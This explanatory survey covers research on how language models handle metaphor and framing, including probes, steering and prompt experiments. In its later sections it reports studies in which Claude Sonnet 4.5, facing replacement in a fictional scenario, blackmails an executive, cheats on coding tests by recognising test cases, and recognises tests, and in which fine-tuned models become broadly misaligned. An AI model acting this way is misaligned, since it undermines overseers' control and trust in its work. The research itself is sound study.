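| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 54.0% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 55.3% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 89.7% | 96.3% | 71.3% | 92.3% |
| GPT-3 Ada (smallest) | 52.3% | 51.3% | 53.0% | 46.3% |
| GPT-3 DaVinci (largest) | 89.3% | 98.7% | 77.3% | 95.7% |
| 15 adults | 99.6% | | 96.4% | |

Guessing would score 50%, so the small models had learned almost nothing that helped, while the largest came close to people. Size was not the only factor. A model with 44 million parameters, trained specifically to judge whether one sentence follows from another, chose the right conclusion 78% of the time.

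The largest PaLM model did less well when it had to answer in its own words. Comșa and colleagues scored it at 71.7% without examples and 88.9% with five. When it was asked whether "I have to move ahead with my project" could imply that a trolley would help, it answered that this was probably a reference to the trolley problem, a puzzle in ethics.

A model can score well on these questions without using a mapping. Dictionaries list a second sense of "solid", roughly "reliable", and a model that has learned both senses can reject the hammer without relating plans to physical objects. Unfamiliar metaphors are a better test because dictionaries don't cover them. *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could interpret new metaphors from Serbian poetry and outperformed earlier AI models.

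Researchers can also measure the probability a model assigns to a metaphor, without asking the model questions. *How Are Metaphors Processed by Language Models?* (Boisson, Ushio and colleagues, 2024) compares sentences such as "These marks are bruises" (literal), "Failures are bruises" (metaphorical) and "Bottles are bruises" (nonsense). It uses perplexity, exp(−(1/*m*) Σ ln *p*ⱼ), where *p*ⱼ is the probability the model gives to word *j* of a sentence with *m* words. Predictable sentences have low perplexity.

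Metaphors were less predictable than literal sentences for nearly all the models. In one set of analogies, such as "Answer is to riddle what key is to lock", metaphors were closer in predictability to nonsense than to literal comparisons. The larger models could still tell metaphors from nonsense when asked directly, so a model can interpret a metaphor that it would rarely write.

### Reliance on familiar words

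Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Unveiling LLMs' Metaphorical Understanding*. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and reported that 15% to 25% of the models' output was conceptually irrelevant to the metaphor. One model, for example, took "The monks had the honor of a lawyer" to mean that the monks had the privilege of legal representation.

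The 15–25% figure is based on distances between embeddings, not a count of wrong answers. Ye and colleagues turned each interpretation into an embedding and measured its distance from a plane through three reference sentences. Two of these were human interpretations of a pair of opposite metaphors, such as "I can eat a lot" and "I eat little", and the third was a model-written sentence on the same subject. The average distance ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4o to 0.29 for a small Llama model. The monks' legal representation scored 0.79, but correct answers also scored above zero. "I have a very large appetite", for the appetite of an elephant, scored 0.14, and "I have a very small appetite", for that of a chipmunk, scored 0.16. Much of the average may therefore reflect ordinary differences in wording.

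Ye and colleagues' second experiment tested whether models use context, following an earlier finding that a model can focus on one word and name the wrong source domain. For example, it may explain "arms race" as competition understood through war because "arms" and "war" often occur together. The researchers gave models a metaphorical word, with or without its sentence, and asked for 20 literal substitutes. They also asked for metaphorical substitutes for literal words. The lists produced with and without the sentence overlapped by roughly 65% to 80%, which they interpret as a sign that models have stored links between metaphorical and literal words.

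People might also produce similar lists, since a sentence often leaves the sense of a familiar word unchanged. The scoring was generous because it counted lists that shared words as fully overlapping and gave partial credit to lists that were only similar. The result for unfamiliar metaphors is more informative, because a model is less likely to have stored links for these and should depend more on the sentence. Yet DeepSeek-R1's overlap fell only from 81% to 75%.

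In a third experiment, Ye and colleagues asked models to detect metaphors in altered sentences. When the metaphorical word was replaced with a related word of the wrong grammatical type, as in "The council complainant by case stated", all seven models detected metaphor more often, with DeepSeek-R1's rate rising from 29% to 46%. The models apparently treated odd wording as a sign of metaphor, which would help them on many ordinary examples even if they didn't understand the mapping.

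### Colour metaphors and what text can teach

Lakoff and Johnson's theory holds that people understand metaphors through bodily experience, which a model trained only on text does not have. Researchers tested how much this matters for colour metaphors, and summarise their study in the Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*. They surveyed colour-seeing adults, colourblind adults, painters and ChatGPT. Each group chose colours for words that have no established colour, including the made-up word "gricker" (Stanford, 2025). The groups also interpreted familiar colour metaphors, such as being "on red alert", and unfamiliar ones, such as "a very pink party".

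Colourblind and colour-seeing adults made very similar choices. ChatGPT's choices were consistent across trials but differed considerably from those of both groups. It also often failed to give a coherent answer when asked to explain a new metaphor in context or to invert its own colour associations. Painters were the most likely to explain new metaphors through their experience of colour.

The agreement between colourblind people and people with typical colour vision suggests that language teaches many of these associations. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* (Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues, 2021) found similar agreement when 64 men who were colourblind and 66 who were not matched colours with emotions. The correlation between the groups was 0.82 when they read colour names and 0.80 when they saw patches of colour. But colourblind people still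 see some colours, so their answers cannot show what people learn from language alone.

ChatGPT's answers are more direct evidence, and they suggest that text can produce stable associations without the reasoning people use to explain them. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot differs from a person in much more than eyesight. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) later reported a more favourable result. GPT-4 rated how strongly 71 colours go with various concepts, and its ratings correlated strongly with people's. However, GPT-4 had also learned from images, and rating an association is easier than explaining a new metaphor.

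### How researchers train a probe

A comprehension test measures only a model's answers, so researchers also look for the mapping in its activations. To train a probe for metaphor, they start with sentences in which people have marked a word as metaphorical or literal. For example, "won" is metaphorical in "We won the argument" and literal in "The Allies won the war". They run each sentence through the model without changing its weights and record the activations for the marked word, a list **h** of several hundred or several thousand numbers.

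They then train a small classifier to predict the label from these numbers. The simplest kind computes *p*(metaphor) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where training determines the weights **w** and the constant *b*, and σ turns the result into a probability. Finally, they test the classifier on sentences outside its training set.

The classifier may score well on the new sentences only because it recognises particular words, such as a verb that is metaphorical in most of the training sentences. One control is to repeat the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. This copy has learned nothing from text, but its activations still differ from word to word, so any success with it comes from the dataset or the classifier.

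*Metaphors in Pre-Trained Language Models* (Aghazadeh, Fayyaz and Yaghoobzadeh, 2022) used this control on the models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Each has 12 layers (successive stages of computation) and about 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers balanced each dataset so that guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | Random weights | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
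| LCC (web pages and news) | 74.9% | 88.3% | 88.1% | 89.3% |
| VUA POS (several word types) | 65.9% | 80.3% | 81.7% | 83.0% |
| VUA Verbs | 66.0% | 78.3% | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| TroFi (51 verbs) | 67.3% | 68.6% | 68.5% | 68.1% |

BERT scored 69% on TroFi, but a control model with random weights did almost as well, so the score is weak evidence that BERT represents metaphor. On the other three datasets, pretraining added 12 to 17 percentage points, which is good evidence that the models had learned something about metaphorical use.

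### Metaphor in the middle layers

Aghazadeh and colleagues also measured how easily a classifier could extract the information from each layer. They calculated how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already had the activations. With *N* examples, *K* possible labels and a message of *L* bits, the compression is *N* log₂ *K* / *L*. A useless layer scores 1, and more informative layers score higher. On the LCC data, the best layers scored between 1.85 and 2.05, compared with 1.05 for random weights.

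Compression generally rose over the first three to six layers and then fell. Aghazadeh and colleagues had predicted a peak in the middle layers. To recognise "won" as a metaphor in "We won the argument", a model needs both the word's basic connection with war (the source domain) and the topic of the sentence, argument (the target domain). When they trained probes to identify these domains, information about the source domain was strongest in layers 2 to 6, while information about the target domain generally increased with depth, so the middle layers contain both.

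The domain probes come closer to testing the mapping than the others, which only separate metaphorical from literal use. But a model could represent both war and argument without matching their parts, such as the two opponents in an argument with the two armies in a war.

Another control is to test a probe on material that differs from its training data. Aghazadeh and colleagues did this with XLM-R, a model trained on many languages, using metaphors in English, Spanish, Russian and Farsi. Probes trained in one language and tested in another scored 75% to 84%, compared with 50% to 53% when the model's weights were random. The probes transferred less well between datasets, even within English. On the English LCC sentences, probes trained on LCC data in another language scored 77% to 78%, while probes trained on the other English datasets scored 61% to 69%.

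This is probably because different teams marked metaphors by different rules. The LCC data also cover similar subjects in all four languages, which could help a probe transfer between them. The results still suggest that XLM-R had learned something about metaphor that does not depend on the words of one language.

Newer work has extended this to models that generate text. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) found that in five such models, a word's activations change from layer to layer in a different pattern when the word is metaphorical than when it is literal. The measure depends only on how the changes are spread across the layers, not on their size. The models evidently process a word like "shark" differently in "The lawyer is a shark", but the pattern does not show which qualities of sharks they have applied to the lawyer.

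### Information that a model may not use

A model may not use the information a probe finds, because the probe's classifier can combine activations in ways that no later layer does. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites a warning about this by the computer scientist Yonatan Belinkov. It also compares probes with prompts on complex analogies and finds that a probe can sometimes recover information that a prompt does not.

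A probe can pass a test on new examples and still be misleading. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic, Claude's developer. The researchers wanted to know whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps a constant record of a character's emotion, even when the character hides it or talks about something else. They trained a probe on several kinds of dialogue to choose among 15 emotions. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues ranged from 39% to 83%, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing.

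The researchers then ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents. The passages it responded to most strongly had little emotional content, and even these responses were weak. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. If they had stopped at the first test, they could have reported a constant emotional state without good evidence.

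### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe can find only the concept that researchers trained it to find, whereas a sparse autoencoder lets them look for concepts without labelling examples first. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers need such a tool because they cannot identify a model's concepts by examining one neuron at a time. A concept usually corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns, an overlap called superposition.

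A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the model's activations into a long list of feature values, then reconstructs the activations from that list. In a common version, it computes the features as **f** = max(0, *A***h** + **b**) and the reconstruction as **ĥ** = *D***f** + **c**. Training adjusts *A*, *D*, **b** and **c** to reduce ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ. The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero for any given passage. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature and name it, for example "disease". They can also compare features between models, as in an experiment described below that masks metaphors in the training data.

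The feature's name is still an interpretation, and the model may not use the feature. Researchers can test whether it does by steering, which means altering the activations while the model runs. They take a direction **v** that seems to represent a concept and replace the activation vector **h** with **h** + α*s***v**, where *s* is the usual size of the activations and α sets the strength. They then check whether the output changes in the way they would expect for that concept. The direction can come from a sparse autoencoder, a probe or a simple difference between average activations.

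*Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) identifies a single direction in a model's activations that separates concrete from abstract uses of words. This direction detects figurative text about as well as a classifier that uses all the activations, and steering along it makes the model's writing more or less figurative. Steering does not select a particular metaphor, however, and the experiment does not test whether it changes the model's conclusions.

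### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues go further in the main part of their study by measuring decisions. They study emotion rather than metaphor, but models also learn emotion concepts from human writing. Predicting what a character will do next often requires some representation of what the character feels. Sofroniew and colleagues asked whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 applies the same concepts when it acts as an assistant.

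They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main patterns in emotionally neutral text. This gave them one direction, or vector, for each emotion without using a sparse autoencoder.

To check that the vectors did not just respond to emotional words, the researchers changed single details in otherwise identical messages. When a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol instead of 1,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, even though the user said they felt great. The vectors also responded in situations unlikely to appear in older human stories. During a long programming task, the "desperate" vector became active when the model's output mentioned how much of its token budget it had used.

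Sofroniew and colleagues first tested the effect on stated preferences. They showed the model pairs of activities from a set of 64, asked it to choose one from each pair, and ranked the activities with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model used to choose half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and about 15% with "hostile" steering.

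They also steered the model in a fictional scenario where it acts as a company's email assistant. It learns that the company will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The table shows how often the model blackmailed him.

| Steering at strength 0.05 | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% |
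| Away from "desperate" | 0% |

The effect was similar on seven programming tasks that had no honest solution. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the test cases. It cheated in about 5% of runs when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% when steered strongly toward it. In one example of cheating under "desperate" steering, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of emotion. A concept can evidently change what a model does without appearing in its words, so counting words in its answers could miss the effect.

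These effects are large, but they come from an artificial intervention, so they show that the vectors can change behaviour but not how much they do so in normal use. Sofroniew and colleagues also ran six variants of the blackmail scenario without steering. The variants that led to more blackmail tended to activate "desperate" more strongly, but this is only a correlation. The researchers had to use an earlier version of the model for this scenario because the final version too often recognised it as a test.

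The effects also did not always grow with the strength of steering. Moderate steering toward "angry" increased blackmail, but stronger steering reduced it, partly because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. The difference between pleasant and unpleasant feelings therefore cannot explain these results alone, and neither can the idea that any disturbance of the activations makes the model behave badly.

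The concepts probably come mostly from pretraining. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same vectors to the model before and after post-training, and the patterns of activity were similar, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and vectors such as "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. This comparison assumes that each vector represents the same concept in both versions.

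Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and do not claim that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions even this narrower term. It argues that an emotion in people reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while Claude's vectors change its output without such a reorganisation. Whichever view is right, the steering results are evidence that a concept learned from text about people can affect an assistant's choices. A comparable test of a conceptual metaphor would be to steer a model with a vector for contagion while it answers a neutral question about crime, and count how often it recommends schools over police.

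## Prompt experiments that change only the framing

Steering requires access to a model's activations, but anyone who can prompt a model can run a prompt experiment. Researchers write two descriptions of the same situation, give each to the model many times in separate conversations, and compare the answers. If the facts are the same in both descriptions, the wording must have caused any difference larger than chance would produce.

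*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) prints a pair of such prompts in full. Both set up ten rounds in which the model and another player each choose one of two actions. If both choose the first action, each gets 3 points, and if both choose the second, each gets 1. If they choose differently, the one who chose the second action gets 5 and the other gets nothing. One prompt calls this a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and names the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". The other doesn't mention a game and names the actions "Cooperate fairly with the other person" and "Exploit the other person for personal gain". Both tell the model to maximise its own points.

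Neither prompt includes the judgement that exploiting people is wrong. A model that avoids the second action because of its name can only have learned that judgement in training. A metaphor would work in the same way. A prompt that calls crime a virus provides only the word, so the idea of finding the source and preventing spread has to come from the model. Prompt experiments can therefore reveal some of what models have learned from text.

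This evidence is indirect, because a model may draw the right entailments from a framing in the prompt but never apply that framing to a neutral question. The experiment also cannot show whether the model learned the entailments in pretraining or from raters in post-training. Two prompts rarely differ only in framing. In the example above, the moral version also omits the name of a famous game and says that the other player is a person.

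*The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) attributes a bias that earlier studies found in models' moral judgements to the order and wording of the options. In a yes/no question, "no" is a verdict, a particular word and the last option printed, and a model might favour it for any of these reasons. An experiment with only two prompts cannot separate them. Researchers need to reverse the options and try several paraphrases. They also need to repeat each prompt to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

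### Crime and other political subjects

Nobody seems to have published a version of the crime experiment that tests language models and counts their answers. The closest study, *Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models* (Flusberg and Holmes, 2024), tested models on a range of framings adapted from research on people, including figurative ones. Models showed some of the effects found in people but not others, and the abstract does not specify which. *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a drawing in which the beast metaphor leads models to recommend punishment and the virus metaphor leads them to recommend reform, but the drawing only illustrates the idea and contains no measurements.

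*Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested contested terms, the rival names that political camps use for the same thing, such as "estate tax" and "death tax" in the United States. Changing the term moved the models' stated position by an average of 0.88 points on the study's scale. For some models and answer formats, it changed which side the model supported.

Building a loaded assumption into the question had a larger effect, averaging 1.22 points. In free text, it ranged from 1.02 points for Qwen 3.6 27B to 2.21 for Mistral Large. The effect was smaller in multiple-choice answers, at 0.37 to 1.26 points, but the two formats are hard to compare because the multiple-choice versions used separately written statements. A loaded assumption also adds a claim to the question, so it is a less pure change of framing than a new label.

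A political label in a prompt suggests which side the user is on. A model that answers differently may be reasoning from the label or agreeing with the user, and the study's subtitle uses the term "ideological mimicry" for the behaviour. Prompts that describe crime as a beast or a virus would have the same problem if people who use the virus metaphor tend to favour social programmes. Descriptions of gains and losses mostly avoid it, because a phrase like "200 people will live" gives little indication of the user's politics.

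### Gain and loss framing

The best-known example is a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, in which a disease threatens 600 people and the reader has to choose between two programmes.

| Version | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people live | A 1/3 chance that all 600 live |
| Loss | 400 people die | A 2/3 chance that all 600 die |

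The versions describe the same two programmes, and each programme saves 200 people on average. Yet people tend to prefer the sure option in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version.

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, reported that GPT-3 also changed its answers predictably with the framing of the question. Most of their experiments were on code, and in one of them they used the term "framing" loosely. They put an irrelevant function before a programming task for Codex, then a code-completion model. The share of correct programs fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the function. In 81% of cases, Codex's output included a line from the irrelevant function, which the model could copy from the prompt without drawing any entailment.

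*Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) found the effect in three chatbots given the disease problem. Each chose one programme in the gain version and the other in the loss version. But when the researchers retested Google's Bard in August 2023, the updated model gave consistent answers.

A model may answer a famous problem consistently only because its developer has fixed that problem. Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) describe a possible case in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* ChatGPT kept failing the Linda problem, in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. The day after Suri posted about this on social media, ChatGPT answered correctly. The researchers suspected further training on human feedback, though the timing alone cannot prove it. They then wrote a new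 problem with the same structure, and ChatGPT made the error in 18 of 20 runs.

The researchers also wrote new prompts for their framing test, this time because many of the original problems involved money, and ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, tended not to give definite answers to such questions. ChatGPT judged an item more effective when the prompt described its features positively than when it gave the same information negatively.

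Newer models still give different advice depending on whether a choice is framed in terms of gains or losses. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on high-stakes decisions at four levels of probability. Switching between the two framings changed the type of recommendation in 36.8% of matched pairs. The figure was 34.2% when the researchers rewrote the fixed templates as conversation, so the effect does not depend on one particular wording. The effect was also clearly larger than the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. It varied widely by model, with Gemini 2.5 Pro changing its recommendation in 14.1% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0% and GPT-4o-mini in 56.5%.

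### Naming the experiment

A model that gives the textbook answer to a textbook problem may be sensitive to framing, or it may have learned how people answered. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate these explanations by independently varying the problem and how the prompt presented it. The prompt either named the psychological experiment or presented the problem as a routine task. The problem was either the textbook one, about a disease, or an invented one with the same structure, about a logistics failure.

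Bose ran the framing test on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with about 160 answers in each condition. The measure is the share of sure-option answers in the gain version minus the share in the loss version. In people, the difference is about 0.50. Some prompts began with a one-sentence persona, either agreeable or sceptical.

| Problem | Experiment named? | No persona | Agreeable persona | Sceptical persona |
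|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | No | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.037 |
| Textbook | Yes | 0.619 | 0.562 | −0.319 |
| Invented | No | 0.019 | 0.037 | −0.144 |
| Invented | Yes | 0.787 | 0.537 | −0.456 |

When the prompt named the experiment and gave no persona, the model chose the sure option in 99.4% of gain versions of the textbook problem and 37.5% of loss versions. This difference of 61.9 percentage points is somewhat larger than in people. When the prompt did not name the experiment, the model nearly always chose the sure option in both versions. The effect therefore came almost entirely from the loss version, where naming the experiment led the model to gamble most of the time.

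The near-zero result without the name calls for some caution, because a model that almost always takes the sure option could be slightly sensitive to framing without ever changing its choice. The sceptical persona offers a partial check. Even when the prompt did not name the experiment, the persona lowered the share choosing the sure option to about half, which left room for a framing effect to appear. The differences were still only 0.037 on the textbook problem and −0.144 on the invented one, where the effect ran opposite to the one seen in people. However, the persona may have changed the answers in other ways.

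Bose found almost no effect when the prompt did not name the experiment, while *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, which covered more models and several probabilities, found changes in about a third of pairs. A strong preference for the sure option in one scenario may also explain this difference. Bose's result is good evidence that naming an experiment can create a framing effect, but not that models have none without the name.

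The effect was larger on the invented problem than on the textbook one. If the model were only recalling the published percentages, the effect should be larger on the textbook problem, since the percentages are for that problem. This is evidence against simple recall, but Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the difference could come from the scenarios themselves.

Two other explanations fit the results. The model may have learned from psychology texts that people in framing experiments avoid risk when outcomes are framed as gains and accept it when they are framed as losses, and may repeat that pattern on any problem with the same structure. Or it may detect that it is being tested and produce the behaviour it predicts the tester wants. Both explanations predict a large effect on problems with invented content once the prompt names the experiment. But the name could also work as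 an instruction, even if the model recognises nothing about the problem.

Bose proposes a further test that gives the experiment the wrong name, such as labelling the disease problem a study on conformity. A model should still treat gains and losses differently if it recognises the problem's structure, but not if it follows the label.

Responses under the sceptical persona support the idea that the model has learned what result to expect. The persona is a single sentence describing someone "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others". When the prompt also named the experiment, the usual framing effect reversed. On the textbook problem, the model chose the sure option about 32 percentage points less often for gains than for losses. This is easier to explain if the model had learned the usual result and the persona led it to answer the opposite way. Bose treats the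 reversal as the effect of one instruction, not of a simulated personality.

Naming the experiment had very different effects on other classic tests. In a conformity test, several scripted participants give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B never went along with them when the experiment was unnamed, but it did 83.3% of the time when the experiment was named. In some of these answers, it identified the correct line and then chose the group's answer.

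Llama 3.3 70B's results were more consistent with simple recall. When the prompt named the experiment and assigned an agreeable persona, the model conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% of trials with invented symbols. Naming a famous experiment does not always reproduce its result, however. The sunk-cost effect is people's tendency to continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it. On gpt-oss-120B, this effect stayed at or near zero in every condition, including when the prompt named the experiment.

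*Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* offers different evidence against the idea that models are just reproducing published results. It tested models on choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The models showed several effects found in people, including the hidden-zero effect, in which people choose differently when the options spell out that taking money today means getting nothing later. But the models lacked other effects that are also in the published literature, which they should have shown if they were reproducing it.

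The preprint traces the models' choices to their embeddings, where large sums of money lie closer to words about delay and the future. This would be an association between words, which is much simpler than a mapping between two subjects. Thibodeau and Boroditsky used their synonym task to test for such associations in people. Few of the experiments on models include a similar control.

### Games with changed descriptions

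Games suit this design because researchers can keep the payoffs fixed while changing the story. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), a preprint, cites earlier work in which people chose differently when the same game was framed as a Wall Street venture rather than a community endeavour. The published version, *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024), reports how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 played several games in different contexts. GPT-3.5 was very sensitive to context and weak at abstract strategy. GPT-4 responded mainly to the game's structure, while LLaMA-2 responded to both structure and context.

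The payoffs help separate the effect of a game's structure from the effect of its story. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) gives payoffs for four games, each a different arrangement of the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 10. Two of the games show the contrast most clearly.

| The model's action | Payoff if the other player cooperates | Payoff if the other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate | 5 | 2 |
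| Prisoner's Dilemma: defect | 10 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Delight: cooperate | 10 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Delight: defect | 5 | 2 |

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, while in Prisoner's Delight, cooperating always earns more. A model that chose based only on its own payoffs would defect in the first game and cooperate in the second, whatever the story, while one that chose based only on the story would make the same choice in both games, given the same story.

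*Same Game, Different Story* reports that, across three models and four games, describing the situation as sharing between friends instead of as business raised the cooperation rate by 30.7 percentage points. That figure already includes a precautionary 30% reduction in the models' measured sensitivity. The paper reconstructed its rates from published results and ran no new trials, so it adds a way of measuring the effect more than independent evidence for it.

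A story about friends may also change what a sensible player expects, even when the payoffs stay the same. In the Stag Hunt, another of the four games, each player gets 10 if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets only 2. A player who defects gets 5 if the other cooperates and 3 if not. Cooperating earns more on average only if the other player is more than one-sixth likely to cooperate, and friends are more likely to cooperate than business rivals. A model that changes its choice in this game may therefore be making a reasonable inference. A change in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma is stronger evidence that the story affects the model's goals, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

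*Framing the Game* (2025) criticises Lorè and Heydari for using only five fixed contexts and for showing models the payoff matrix, which reveals that they are playing a game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) measured the effect of stating payoffs by giving 14 models realistic stories with the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma or of Chicken, a game in which the worst outcome comes when neither side backs down. Adding explicit payoffs made the models choose a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own action, 7.7 percentage points more often. The share of choices that were best for everyone together fell by 10.6 points.

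In 490 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that gave only the payoffs, models defected, which is the equilibrium choice, 91.2% of the time on average. Many textbooks teach that answer, so a bare table of payoffs isn't a neutral description, just as "crime is a problem" was not a neutral control in the human studies. The table may lead a model to apply the vocabulary of game theory, in which a player maximises a score. But explicit numbers also make the best action easier to calculate, and the comparison cannot separate these two effects.

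Some changes in framing have large effects. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote in which a voter's own interest may conflict with the group's. Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose one of the two options 4.3% of the time when the description emphasised the risk to the individual, and 68.8% of the time when it emphasised cooperation. The size of the shift varied between model families, and the result comes from only one pair of prompts.

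*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) made a narrower change, close to a single word. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt includes information about how similar the players are. Models cooperated less when the wording emphasised the players' differences than when it emphasised what they had in common. This result makes sense if the models have learned from text that people cooperate more readily with those who resemble them.

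These experiments are good evidence that the description alone can change a model's choices, even when the payoffs stay the same. They are weaker evidence about conceptual metaphor, because a model told that two players are friends can directly apply what it knows about friends, without carrying it over from another subject.

### Metaphor prompts

A framing could also improve a model's reasoning if it supplied a helpful structure. Kramer (2025), in *Conceptual Metaphor Theory as a Prompting Paradigm for Large Language Models*, claims that it does. He gave four models instructions that explained source and target domains and told them to reason by mapping one to the other, with worked examples such as "time is money" and "the world is a stage". On a benchmark of 100 tasks, he compared their answers with the same models' answers without the instructions. According to his abstract, the metaphor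 prompts improved accuracy and clarity and did better on every type of task.

The experiment does not support such a broad claim. The models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, which was small even for early 2025, and small models often benefit from any instruction that makes them work step by step. Kramer did not compare the metaphor instructions with equally long instructions that had worked examples but no metaphors, so the improvement could come from the extra guidance alone.

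The scoring is a bigger problem. A single model, Llama 3.3 70B, graded the answers from 1 to 5, and its prompt labelled one answer as the baseline and the other as "CMT-prompted" (CMT stands for conceptual metaphor theory). These labels may have biased the grades in favour of the CMT answer. The template also always put the baseline first, so a bias toward the second answer would have had the same effect.

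Many of the criteria rewarded metaphor itself. One criterion for explanations was how effective the analogy or metaphor was, and one for reading tasks was how completely the answer linked the source and target domains. A model told to name both domains will score well on the reading criterion even if it understands the subject no better. Kramer also reports less uniform results in his discussion than in his abstract. He calls Gemma2's and Mistral's scores on metaphorical passages inconsistent and describes mixed results on inflation and competition.

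Questions with correct answers would be a fairer test, and Gentner and Gentner's circuit problems are well suited to it. A prompt that compares electric current to flowing water should help a model with batteries, and one that compares it to a moving crowd should help with parallel resistors, a pattern that longer instructions alone would not produce.

Sengupta, Muschalik and colleagues take a similar approach with language in *Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-based NLI through Shapley Interactions*. They ask models whether one sentence follows from another when the text contains a metaphor such as "rising crime", and test whether giving the models the metaphor's source and target domains helps. They note that models identify metaphors very well but struggle with inferences that depend on interpreting them correctly. Kramer's scoring could easily miss this weakness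 because it gives credit for naming the parts of a metaphor.

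## Training experiments that remove or add metaphors

In *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhibo Hu and colleagues changed models' training text rather than their prompts. They added metaphor-rich text to some models' training data and deleted metaphors from that of others. They measured how far harmful behaviour learned on one subject spread to others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This outcome differs from a conclusion that follows from a particular metaphor, such as a preference for police over schools.

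### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, so its misalignment (acting against the interests or intentions of the people it should serve) was much broader than the training examples.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each subject, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Copies of GPT-4o fine-tuned on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, while copies fine-tuned on correct answers did not. One copy fine-tuned on wrong answers about car maintenance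 suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

A dataset with 25% bad health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment, although insecure code had to make up 75%. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, so it is not simply a loss of that training.

Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sorts existing explanations into three groups, which attribute the effects to a misaligned character, the intent implied by the data, or the training process itself. Hu and colleagues look for the cause in the language of the training data.

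### Metaphors as a bridge between subjects

Their example is the word "bypass". It literally means going around a physical obstacle, but medical advice can also use it for getting around a precaution. A model that learns to recommend bypassing precautions in medicine may learn something general about evading controls, and then recommend evading them in computer security too. On this hypothesis, the behaviour transfers because both subjects use metaphors from the same source domain.

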